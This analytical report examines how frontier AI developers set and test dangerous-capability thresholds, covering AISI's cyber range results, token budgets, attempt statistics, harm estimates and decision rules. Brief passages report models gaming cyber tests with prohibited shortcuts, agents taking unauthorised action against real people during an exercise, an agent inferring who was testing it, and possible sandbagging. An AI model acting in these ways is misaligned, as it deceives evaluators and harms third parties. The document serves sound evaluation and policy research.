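Published counts for the last two models disagree, for different reasons. Anthropic gave AISI two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, versions saved at different points in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the first took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6. Anterola and colleagues list the two as one model, pairing the first checkpoint's average of 22 steps with the newer one's 6 takeovers. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Anthropic's partners received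 the newer checkpoint, so the April result understated what their version could do.

Anterola and colleagues use the GPT-5.5 result from OpenAI's system card, the document that accompanies a release, which gives 2 takeovers in 10 attempts. AISI later reported 3 in 10 and gave no reason for the change. The difference hardly matters, because a model with a true success rate of 25% would succeed twice in ten attempts about 28% of the time and three times about 25% of the time.

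The difference between 3 and 6 takeovers is weak evidence that the newer checkpoint had improved. If the two checkpoints were equally good and their nine takeovers fell at random among the twenty attempts, the newer one would get six or more of them about 18% of the time. Its results on AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", are better evidence of improvement. It completed that network in 3 of 10 attempts, and the first checkpoint had never completed it.

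A takeover in this test also doesn't show that a model can automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", which is the first half of OpenAI's High threshold. The simulated network is small, the attacker already has a way in, no defenders are watching, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack weakly defended systems on its own but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. Anterola and colleagues say that Mythos Preview meets the High threshold. The evidence for that is stronger on the second half, because the model also found a previously unknown software vulnerability by itself.

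### Success depends on the token budget

Evaluators have to stop an attempt at some point, usually by capping the tokens. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million, as AISI did in many earlier attempts, would have recorded zero takeovers for Mythos Preview as well.

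Success on AISI's cyber tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If a protocol restricts any model with a success rate of at least 20%, this model is below the threshold at 2 million tokens, reaches it at about 14 million and is above it at 50 million. Two honest testers using different budgets could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same model, so the threshold has no definite meaning until the protocol specifies a budget.

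The token budget also affects estimates of how fast models improve. AISI measures a model's cyber time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, the horizon rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models make better use of the extra tokens, so the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at the higher budget.

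Scores don't keep rising with extra spending on every test. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model that AISI tested stopped improving within the usual budget, probably because a model can't check medical advice by trying it out, as it can with code or an attack. According to METR (2026), a plain score is enough where extra spending barely changes it, but where spending helps a lot, the measure has to take it into account. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that an apparent plateau may come from a time limit or a cap on turns, so evaluators also need to check why a score has stopped rising.

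### How many attempts are enough

A budget and a success rate still don't settle how often testers must repeat the attempt. Suppose a model takes over the network with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model succeeds at a task on 5% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. In the other 60% of cases, testers report zero successes for a model that can do the task. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, they need 59 attempts, the smallest n for which 0.95^n is at most 0.05.

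The same formula shows which success rates can be ruled out when a system never succeeds. The probability of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)^10, which falls to 5% when p is about 26%. At the usual 95% confidence with a one-sided bound, zero successes in ten attempts is therefore compatible with any true success rate up to about 26%.

| | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 20 attempts | 59 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
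| Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 45% |
| If the true rate is 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 95% |
| If the true rate is 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% | more than 99% |
| Highest true rate compatible with no successes | 45% | 26% | 14% | 5% |

Anterola and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6's success probability as below 0.05 after 0 takeovers in 10 attempts, which are too few to support that figure. They give the same figure for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex, with even less evidence. Their table shows 15 and 10 attempts for these models, but only five attempts by each were allowed up to 100 million tokens, and no model has completed the network with as few as 10 million. Five failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%.

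The average number of steps completed is some further evidence that the older models' true rates were low. A model that typically stops after 11 of 32 steps is probably far from finishing. This is less clear for Opus 4.6, which averaged 16, because models that averaged 22 finished several times.

Even a 5% success rate can be worth worrying about, because an attacker can make repeated attempts too. Somebody who tries 59 similarly vulnerable networks, using a model that succeeds 5% of the time, has a 95% chance of taking over at least one. Real victims may notice failed attempts and respond. AISI's simulated network doesn't include such responses, so this estimate is a rough guide for poorly defended targets only.

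Running 59 attempts is also fairly cheap. An attempt with up to 50 million tokens on AISI's narrower cyber tasks cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so 59 attempts would cost about $600 on average. An attempt with 100 million tokens would cost perhaps twice as much. Repeating this across many tasks, models and settings costs more, but that isn't a good reason for a large developer to stop at ten attempts on the one test that determines a release.

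### A proposed minimum for every company

Anterola and colleagues want a minimum threshold that would apply to all developers, though each could adopt a stricter one. The threshold has several levels because a model that is good at finding software flaws may not be as good at carrying out whole attacks. At the lowest level, a developer would have to add safeguards once a model's rate of full takeovers in The Last Ones is distinguishable from zero when tested with a fixed harness and a budget of 100 million tokens. Higher levels cover finding vulnerabilities without human help and carrying out whole attacks on hardened targets.

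This proposal is much more precise than the company thresholds. It specifies the test and the budget, and it requires testers to register the number of attempts in advance so that they can't stop testing when the results suit them. Under this rule, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have triggered safeguards in April 2026.

A single success can trigger the rule, although its designers added a statistical test to prevent one lucky attempt from deciding the outcome. The rule applies only when the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. That lower end is the smallest true success rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur with a chosen small probability, such as 2.5%. If the true rate were zero, no attempt would succeed, so even one success puts the lower end above zero.

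Requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero is equivalent to requiring at least one success, so a single lucky attempt still decides the outcome. If a model has succeeded once, its true success rate can't be zero, so the lower end is above zero at any confidence level the testers choose. After one success in ten attempts, it is about 0.25%. If the model has never succeeded, the lower end is exactly zero.

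The number of attempts then determines how strict the rule is. A developer whose model has a true rate of 5% has a 60% chance of avoiding the safeguards if it registers ten attempts, and a 77% chance if it registers five. Registering the number in advance prevents a developer from changing it later but not from choosing a low one. With 59 attempts, the rule would trigger safeguards for the 5% model almost every time, but also for a model with a true rate of 1% nearly half the time.

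A better rule would put the burden of proof on the developer. It would set a success rate, say 5%, and require safeguards unless the developer can show with 95% confidence that the model's rate is lower. That takes 59 attempts without a success, or 93 with at most one. A developer could then no longer avoid safeguards by running few attempts. Anterola and colleagues avoided specifying a rate because people could dispute any number above zero. But choosing the number of attempts amounts to choosing a rate, and it is easier to argue openly about 5% than about whether ten attempts are enough.

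An "at least one" rule is also sensitive to false successes. The AI Security Institute found that every model it checked for this behaviour had tried prohibited shortcuts in cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of test runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Not all of these attempts would have produced a false takeover, but a single one that did could trigger the safeguards, so someone has to read the record of each success before counting it.

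The fixed budget of 100 million tokens will become outdated for much the same reason as a training compute threshold. As the price of tokens falls, an attacker can buy more for the same money. Success on The Last Ones was still rising when AISI stopped at 100 million tokens, so a model that fails at the official budget may succeed at a larger one that criminals can afford a year later.

### Measuring the elicitation gap

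Researchers can't measure the elicitation gap directly because they don't know the best result a skilled, well-funded user could get. But they can improve one test condition at a time and record the gain, which gives a minimum for the gap.

A test can underestimate what a model can do if the token budget is too small or the software around the model is poorly suited to the task. AISI's budget experiments show this most clearly. When AISI increased the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's cyber time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Anyone who relied on the smaller test would have underestimated the length of task the model could handle by a factor of about six. Software also matters. When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses (the software used to run the model), the scores differed by about 36 percentage points, so software accounted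 for at least that much of the higher score on that test.

Several small shortcomings in a test can add up to a large gap. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) consider nine features of a test setup, such as tools, prompts and reasoning settings. If each one lets the model show 90% of what it could otherwise do, and the losses multiply, the test captures 0.9^9, or about 39%, of the model's ability. This assumes that the features don't compensate for one another, which they sometimes do. When they use losses estimated from published results, they get 12% instead of 39%, but they acknowledge that four of their comparisons change the model as well as the setup, so the 12% is best read as an illustration.

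Their main study instead measures the gap between the models in academic papers and the best models available when the researchers ran their tests. They rank models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Among 12,668 papers, the median gap was 10.45 points, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Among the 746 papers that gave a test date and a model with a score on the index, the median was only 3.52 points, so the larger figure may partly reflect guessed dates. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether the researchers had turned reasoning on. A policymaker who reads in such a paper that "AI" can't do something often can't tell which system failed or how it was configured.

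Tests can also miss a capability for mundane reasons. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined the records of 6,390 test runs and found refusals and faulty use of tools among the problems. A model that refuses to attack a network, or can't get its software to start, scores zero, as does a model that lacks the skill. Even 59 attempts won't reveal the capability if they all have the same fault.

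To narrow the gap in its own tests, the AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models access to the open internet and asks developers to switch off the filters that normally block hacking requests. This brings the test closer to what a capable attacker could achieve, but it can be dangerous. In a 2026 exercise, AISI ran seven models 122 times under these conditions, and agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Testers therefore need much better containment to get a reliable upper estimate of a model's abilities than to get a low estimate.

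AISI is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more computation no longer lets a model complete harder tasks, and to forecast the results of long runs from short ones. Neither problem is solved. Without such methods, testers have to do the long runs or leave part of the gap unmeasured.

### When models outgrow the test

A test can locate a model's limit only if the model fails some of it. In August 2025 GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's capture-the-flag exercises, and three months later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76%, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Cybench, another standard set of exercises, no longer helps compare the strongest models, which score about 93% on it according to Anterola and colleagues.

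AISI's narrow cyber tasks are also now too easy to show the limits of the leading models. The longest takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six in every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. Without that cap, the leading models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. AISI keeps the cap partly so that it can compare models over time. It says the cap understates what models can do, so a regulator shouldn't treat the capped figure as a model's real limit.

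METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of software task that the model completes half the time. It considers values above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. In June 2026 it published three incompatible estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, and did not regard any of them as robust. If a protocol set its threshold at 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be far below it on the first estimate and well above it on the other two.

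Horizon estimates become very unstable near the length of a test's longest tasks because they depend heavily on the slope of a fitted curve. Evaluators fit the curve to a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths, usually assuming that the logarithm of the odds of success falls by a constant amount each time the task doubles in length. The horizon is the length at which the odds are even, so their logarithm is zero. If a model succeeds on 90% of eight-hour tasks, the longest available, its odds are 9 to 1, and their natural logarithm is 2.2. If the logarithm falls by 1 per doubling, it reaches zero after 2.2 doublings, and the horizon is about 37 hours. If it falls by 0.5 per doubling, it reaches zero after 4.4 doublings, and the horizon is about 168 hours.

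Shorter tasks would hardly help an evaluator choose between these curves, because on one-hour tasks the first implies a 99.4% success rate and the second 97.6%. Counting a few runs differently could move the estimate from one curve to the other. Only longer tasks would settle the question, and evaluators need to write them and, ideally, pay experts to spend days on each one for comparison.

AISI expects its simulated networks to reach their limit too, and is building new ones with active defenders and monitoring. The new networks would also be closer to the hardened targets in OpenAI's wording. But a threshold tied to the old network, such as the lowest level of the proposed floor, won't distinguish between leading models once they all complete that network.

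### From "not shown" to "not capable"

A developer that wants to release a model without extra safeguards usually needs an argument like this one:

1. The model did not complete the task in testing.
2. If it could complete the task often enough to be dangerous, the testers made enough attempts to see it succeed.
3. The testers drew out about as much ability as a skilled and well-funded attacker could.
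4. The model tried as hard in the test as it would in real use.
5. A model that could do the harmful thing in the world could also complete the test task.
6. So the model is not capable of the harmful thing.

For Claude Opus 4.6, which failed ten times, the premise about the number of attempts holds only if a success rate below 26% is harmless. That is doubtful when an attacker can choose among many targets. The premise about elicitation fails because results on The Last Ones were still improving when the budget ran out.

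The premise about effort is the hardest to check, because models can recognise tests and behave differently in them. In one experiment, described on its blog, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that an agent in an isolated test environment worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research activity, despite initial countermeasures. The experiment doesn't show that this made the agent perform worse, but a model that detects a test might refuse requests it would otherwise accept, or deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Giving the model more attempts doesn't help, because it can hold back every time. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, but failing to detect it doesn't establish that it is absent.

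The premise that the test is no harder than the real thing is better supported. Because The Last Ones has no defenders, a model that can't take it over would probably do no better against a similar network that has them. A failure is therefore more reassuring than it would be on a defended network, though a takeover is less alarming. But a model can fail because of an obstacle that has little to do with the danger being tested. AISI built Cooling Tower to test attacks on industrial equipment, and the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, so its failure revealed little about its ability to carry out such attacks.

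Despite these objections, the test supports a narrower conclusion. Opus 4.6 never took over the network in ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens and AISI's harness, so its success rate under those conditions is probably below 26%. A protocol can use this result if its threshold specifies the same conditions and allows a success rate of up to 26%. A developer who claims more has to defend each of the other premises separately, with more attempts, results at several token budgets, a review of the transcripts and some evidence that the model was trying. When AISI published a template for such "inability" arguments about offensive hacking in November 2024, the best models were still far from completing the network, so a developer could defend most of those premises by pointing to how early the models failed.

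## Thresholds based on expected harm

A success rate of 26% may be tolerable for one kind of attack and disastrous for another, depending on how many people would use the model to attempt it and how much damage each success would do. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then using that to determine the capability that testers should look for.

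A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. Other industries already use such limits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries require operators to keep reducing a risk that falls between two such limits until the cost of reducing it further is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

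### From acceptable harm to a test score

After choosing a risk threshold, a developer or regulator builds a risk model that traces the steps from a capability to a harm. The developer or regulator then sets the capability threshold at the level of capability where the estimated risk exceeds the risk threshold.

For misuse such as hacking, the expected harm in a year is

N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm per success. A rule about an AI model needs the difference the model makes, which is N × P × h with the model minus N × P × h without it.

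In the invented protocol, the company guessed the threshold of 20 break-ins. It could instead have calculated a threshold from expected harm. Suppose the model would lead to 1,000 additional attacks a year on small firms, each successful attack would cost $500,000, and the company will accept at most $100 million of added harm a year. If P is the share of attacks that succeed, then 1,000 × P × $500,000 can be at most $100 million, so P can be at most 20%. If a model that breaks into 20 of the fifty simulated networks would succeed against about 20% of real firms, then 20 is the right threshold. With 2,000 additional attacks, the acceptable success rate would fall to 10%, and the company would have to lower the threshold even though the model is the same.

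A common unit of harm also lets a company compare the risks of hacking with those of weapons work. Without one, it may unknowingly tolerate far more risk in one area than in another. Choosing the limit early matters because a company with a finished model has a strong motive to find the model's risk acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues likewise place the choice of criteria in the planning stage of risk management, before anyone analyses a particular risk.

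Like Google DeepMind's harm-based wording, risk thresholds depend on estimates that are easy to dispute, and there is little data on past incidents to settle the disputes. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, and that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now.

### A worked calculation for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues do the calculation for a model as capable as Mythos Preview. They start from worldwide cybercrime damage of $500 billion a year without AI, a 2026 estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion.

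They then divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. They assume that public access to the model would add 5,000 attempts (10%) and that 60% of these would succeed, which is how often the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview took over the AI Security Institute's simulated network. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion. The table groups the ten kinds of attack by the attackers' skill.

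| Kind of attack | Harm per year without AI | Added by public access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Email fraud against businesses, ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.25 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft against large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Attacks on hardened organisations, suppliers and critical infrastructure | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |
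| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

Only the $500 billion total has an outside source. The authors say they guessed the division among kinds of attack, the number of added attempts and most of the success rates. The 60% success rate was measured, but only on the undefended practice network. When they instead multiply the estimated chances of completing each phase of such an attack, they get 8.4%, which would reduce the total to about $52 billion.

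The calculation also leaves out part of its own formula, because it counts the attacks that the model adds but assumes that existing attackers do no better than before. If they used the model too and also succeeded 60% of the time, large-company ransomware would cause 55,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $132 billion, and the added harm would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion. The calculation also ignores how AI could reduce harm by helping defenders. If better defences prevented three quarters of the added harm in the first two rows, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

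The model's test results hardly affect the total, which is a problem for a method meant to produce a capability threshold. A model that never took over the simulated network would still add $49.9 billion a year in harm, nearly all of it from phishing, fraud and common malware. That is about fifty times the $1 billion that Anterola and colleagues use as their reference for acceptable harm. On these numbers, a developer could keep its model below the takeover threshold and still exceed the harm limit. Anterola and colleagues say their proposed takeover threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures, and it can't, because those figures would lead to a different threshold.

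### How the form of release changes the result

The calculation is more useful for comparing ways of releasing the same model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by a factor for each form of release, with public access through the developer's servers set at 1. Letting anyone download the model doubles the harm to $135.8 billion, because users can then remove its safeguards. Filtering dangerous requests reduces it to $39.3 billion. Restricting access to vetted customers reduces it to $0.32 billion, and allowing use only inside the company reduces it to less than $0.01 billion.

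To stay below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut exposure to 1/67.9, or about 1.5%, of what it is under public access. The permitted exposure is 7.4% if baseline cybercrime damage is at the low end of its confidence interval, and 0.74% if it is at the high end.

Vetted access meets this requirement only because of further guesses. The factors are based on the assumption that vetting keeps out nearly all unskilled criminals but lets through 9% of the exposure to the most capable attackers, such as states, who can pose as legitimate customers. This adds little expected harm in the model, since those attackers gain almost nothing from AI. If the last row of the table were $20 billion instead of $0.25 billion, between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion of that harm would remain under vetted access. Still, the 1.5% gives an auditor something to check. A developer that relies on vetting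 would have to show how often impostors get through, customers' accounts are stolen and users defeat the safeguards.

The $1 billion limit comes from California's SB 53, which concerns a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in damage, or kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The calculation instead adds up a year of separate attacks. A hundred thousand frauds of $10,000 each reach $1 billion, though none is a catastrophe. Conversely, a 1% yearly chance of one $50 billion attack has an expected harm of only $0.5 billion, so it passes the test even though it is the kind of event the law addresses. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and treat the figure as an order of magnitude. A protocol aimed at catastrophes would need a separate limit on the probability of very large single events.

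### Why biology yields no number

The same formula applies to biological weapons, with casualties in place of dollars. An attacker has to get through several stages, from planning and obtaining materials to production and release, so P is the product of the chances of success at each stage. If an attacker has a 20% chance of planning correctly, a 1% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 5% chance of releasing the result effectively, the overall chance is 1 in 10,000. A model that guaranteed correct planning would raise it only to 1 in 2,000, while one that raised the chance of laboratory success from 1% to 10% would raise it to 1 in 1,000.

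Language models have so far helped most with information, while the hardest stages are mainly physical or depend on practical skill. This is somewhat reassuring, but less than the multiplication suggests, because an attacker may have several routes through a stage. Three independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 27% chance that at least one works. Automated laboratories and design tools may also lower the physical barriers.

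These numbers are invented because nobody has real ones. In cybercrime, researchers can check an estimate against breach reports and victim surveys. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare to establish how often they are attempted, how often the whole sequence of stages succeeds, or how many casualties are typical. Experts can estimate the chance of success at each stage, but future data is unlikely to show which estimates were right.

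Existing tests don't fill the gap either. Anterola and colleagues found none that covers the whole sequence, that several organisations have validated and that the best models don't already max out. Models have reached the ceiling on written questions about planning. On a test of practical virology knowledge, GPT-5.5 scored about 52% and human experts about 22%, but answering questions about laboratory work doesn't demonstrate the ability to do it.

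Uplift trials come closer. In Anthropic's trials, people with access to Claude Opus 4 produced protocols that scored 1.82 times as high as those of people without it. The ratio for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just below the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and came without confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be noise. Alternatively, Opus 4.6 may have detected the test and given less help than it could.

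Anthropic's system cards from April 2026 show how a company decides without such evidence. In the card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the upper biological threshold, which concerns weapons far worse than past catastrophes. It also said it was hard to be confident about the lower threshold, which concerns help for people with basic technical training. Anthropic keeps the precautions for the lower threshold in place for both Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview anyway.

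Anterola and colleagues sketch a future threshold that would apply when a model doubles an attacker's chance of success, with most of the gain at the physical stages. They would estimate this by simulation from experts' judgments about each stage, which are still missing. But doubling a one-in-a-billion chance adds far less risk than doubling a one-in-a-hundred chance. Koessler and colleagues warn against ratios for this reason, noting that 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from sharks. Until someone has a defensible estimate of the starting risk, a biological threshold can limit how much a model helps an attacker but not how much harm it may cause.

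### A threshold for the pace of AI research

Automating AI research has no particular victims, so there is no number of attempts or harm per success to put into the formula. The worry is that other dangers would arrive faster than people can prepare for them, so companies have based this threshold on the pace of progress. Anthropic's scaling policy sets it at double the earlier rate, or two years' worth of progress in one, if automation could plausibly account for much of the increase. OpenAI's framework refers to a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

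Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold for all companies of five times the trend rate of progress for at least three months. They show that this gives the same 12 months of extra progress as a year at Anthropic's threshold of twice the trend. Three months at the fivefold rate gives 15 months of progress, and a year at the doubled rate gives 24. But a developer that moved at four times the trend would gain three extra years of progress every year without reaching the fivefold threshold, though it would exceed Anthropic's.

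Both rules need a baseline rate from a fixed period. If the baseline kept including the latest models, it would rise as progress steadily accelerated, and the ratio might never get high enough to cause alarm. OpenAI uses 2024, and Anthropic used 2018 to 2024 in earlier versions of its policy. The longer period gives a more stable estimate, but if progress had already sped up by 2024, using that year alone gives a higher baseline and therefore a more lenient threshold.

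Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview contains the scores needed for a trial calculation. The model scored 161 on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 on that index 134 days earlier, so the rate of increase was 43.6 points a year. Anterola and colleagues' baseline is the rise from Claude 3 Opus (122) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (138) over 357 days, or 16.4 points a year. The ratio is about 2.7, well short of five. To reach five, Mythos Preview would have had to gain 30 points instead of 16.

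A ratio of 2.7 is more than double, but Anthropic's rule applies to a whole year of progress. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Mythos Preview in April 2026, the score rose 23 points in 407 days, about 1.3 times the baseline. Much of the apparent leap therefore made up for slow progress before Opus 4.5. Two models are also weak evidence of a trend, and the scores are approximate readings from the system card. A company could lower its measured rate by releasing a model later.

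The measurement also always lags. Mythos Preview's score reflects research done before the model was available to help, so any acceleration it causes will appear only in its successors' scores. A threshold on pace can confirm that research has sped up, but a developer that wants advance warning also needs to track how much of the research its models are doing.

### Ten developers and a rising baseline

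The cyber calculation puts the harm added by Mythos Preview at $67.9 billion compared with a world without AI, $18 billion compared with a model that never completes the simulated network, and $12 billion compared with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the same month. These figures are compatible because each measures marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what other tools already make possible, against a different baseline.

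There is a good case for measuring a model's marginal risk against the tools that exist today. If criminals can get the same help elsewhere, withholding the model deprives legitimate users of it without protecting anyone.

Suppose ten developers each release a model that adds $0.9 billion of expected harm a year, under a rule that allows each release to add up to $1 billion. Each developer measures the harm its model adds to a world that already includes the earlier releases, so all ten comply, even though together they add $9 billion a year. If each releases another such model the next year, they add another $9 billion a year, and the rule allows that too.

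An absolute limit would stop them. If the ten together may add at most $5 billion, the first five releases bring the total to $4.5 billion and the sixth would exceed the limit. But the sixth model is no more dangerous than the first, and its developer was just slower. Somebody therefore has to decide how to divide the limit among developers, as with a fishing quota.

Marginal risk is also misleading if the ten models are interchangeable. Attackers who lose access to one switch to another, so each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its model alone would change nothing, even though withdrawing all ten would prevent real harm. Koessler and colleagues add that if developers may count the models they expect from competitors, each can behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

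Some companies avoid the drift by fixing the baseline. OpenAI's biological threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's cyber threshold compares it with a world without generative AI. Amazon compares its models with current public tools, so its baseline moves as those tools improve. The drawback of a fixed baseline is that after a few years nearly every new model will exceed it, and regulators will no longer be able to use it to identify which models need attention. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, still described the choice of baseline as an open question.

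The choice also affects how companies rate failures of their safeguards. When Anthropic made its model Claude Fable 5 available again, it published an early draft of a severity scale for jailbreaks, which are unusual prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards. A scale of this kind could rate a jailbreak by the help it unlocks beyond what anyone can get freely. In June, a jailbreak that makes a model write a working attack program would get a high rating. If a freely downloadable model could write the same program without a jailbreak by December, the rating would drop to zero, though attackers would be no less capable than before. The company could correctly conclude that fixing the jailbreak is no longer urgent, but others might wrongly conclude that the danger has passed. Publishing a second rating, measured against what was freely available in a fixed year, would distinguish the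 urgency of the fix from the level of danger.

### Whose tolerance for risk

Regulators have mostly copied their risk limits from other industries, and those limits vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. A probability of one in 10 million would be acceptable under British rules for transporting dangerous substances but unacceptable under Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels. A developer that can choose which precedent to follow can therefore justify almost any threshold.

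The alternatives are to infer a limit from risks people already take, such as driving, or to weigh costs against benefits. Driving is a poor guide because drivers benefit from the trip, while the victim of an AI-assisted fraud may never have used the model. Weighing costs against benefits has a related problem, since the overall balance can look favourable even when the benefits go to a company and its customers and the losses fall on strangers.

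*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford white paper, asked experts who should decide. In autumn 2024, 166 people in government, business, universities and civil society answered on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
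| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Academic and research institutions should have input | 1.43 |
| AI companies should have input | 1.12 |
| The people most affected by the risks should have input | 1.04 |
| The public should have input | 0.66 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |

The experts clearly don't trust companies to set thresholds on their own, yet they scored companies' input higher than input from the public or the people most affected. Some participants said the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. That is a fair objection to letting the public choose a token budget or a number of attempts. It is a weak objection to letting them help decide how much risk of harm to accept in return for which benefits, because technical knowledge helps people estimate a risk but doesn't settle whether they should be willing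 to bear it.

The survey can't show what the public would accept. A separate consultation was open to anyone, but only 45 people took part, all self-selected. No one in either group was asked to name an acceptable level of risk. The experts gave an average score of 0.00 to the idea that exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release, mainly because they don't trust current risk estimates.

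## Acting when the evidence is inconclusive

A company with a finished model has to decide whether to add safeguards, even if nobody trusts the risk estimates. Under a show-danger rule, the company adds them once tests have shown that the model is dangerous. Under a rule-out rule, it adds them unless tests have shown that the model is not dangerous. The two rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear, but evidence about new AI models is seldom clear.

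### One test result, two decisions

Suppose a protocol counts a model as dangerous if it succeeds at a certain attack more than 10% of the time. Testers make 20 attempts and see one success. With a one-sided 95% bound in each direction, the true success rate could be as low as 0.3% or as high as 22%. Because the rate could be on either side of 10%, the company releases the model without safeguards under a show-danger rule but adds them under a rule-out rule.

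The table shows how often the rules conflict at the same level of confidence.

| Attempts | Successes that rule danger out | Successes on which the rules conflict | Successes that show danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None low enough | 0 to 4 | 5 or more |
| 100 | 0 to 4 | 5 to 15 | 16 or more |
| 500 | 0 to 38 | 39 to 61 | 62 or more |

After 20 attempts, even a model that has failed every time is still in the disputed range. More testing narrows that range, but a model whose true success rate is close to 10% may stay in it no matter how long testing continues.

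If a rule requires safeguards until a developer has ruled out a capability, the developer can't avoid them by testing very little. But it still has a reason to pick tests that its model will fail, such as tests with a small token budget.

Anthropic's scaling policy contained a rule-out rule in 2025. It required stronger safeguards if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it, as Anthropic explained when it announced those safeguards for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying models that "reach" the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. That wording doesn't settle what to do with a model that may have reached the threshold, although OpenAI has repeatedly chosen to add the safeguards in such cases.

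### When safeguards are worth their cost

Which rule is better depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose safeguards cost C and would prevent a loss L if the model is dangerous, which has probability p. Without safeguards the expected loss is p × L, so they are worth buying when p × L is greater than C, or

p > C / L.

If safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent a $1 billion loss, they are worth their cost whenever the probability of danger exceeds 5%. A company that waits until danger is more likely than not is acting as if the safeguards cost $500 million, half as much as the loss.

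This is an argument for using a rule-out rule only when safeguards are cheap compared with the harm. If the safeguards cost $50 million and the worst plausible loss is $60 million, the company should release the model without them unless the probability of danger is above 83%.

The calculation needs a value for p, and nobody has a reliable one, but rough estimates are sometimes enough. If one expert puts the probability at 8% and another at 30%, both should favour safeguards. If their estimates are 1% and 20%, they should favour different decisions, so the company needs either a way to weigh the experts or better evidence.

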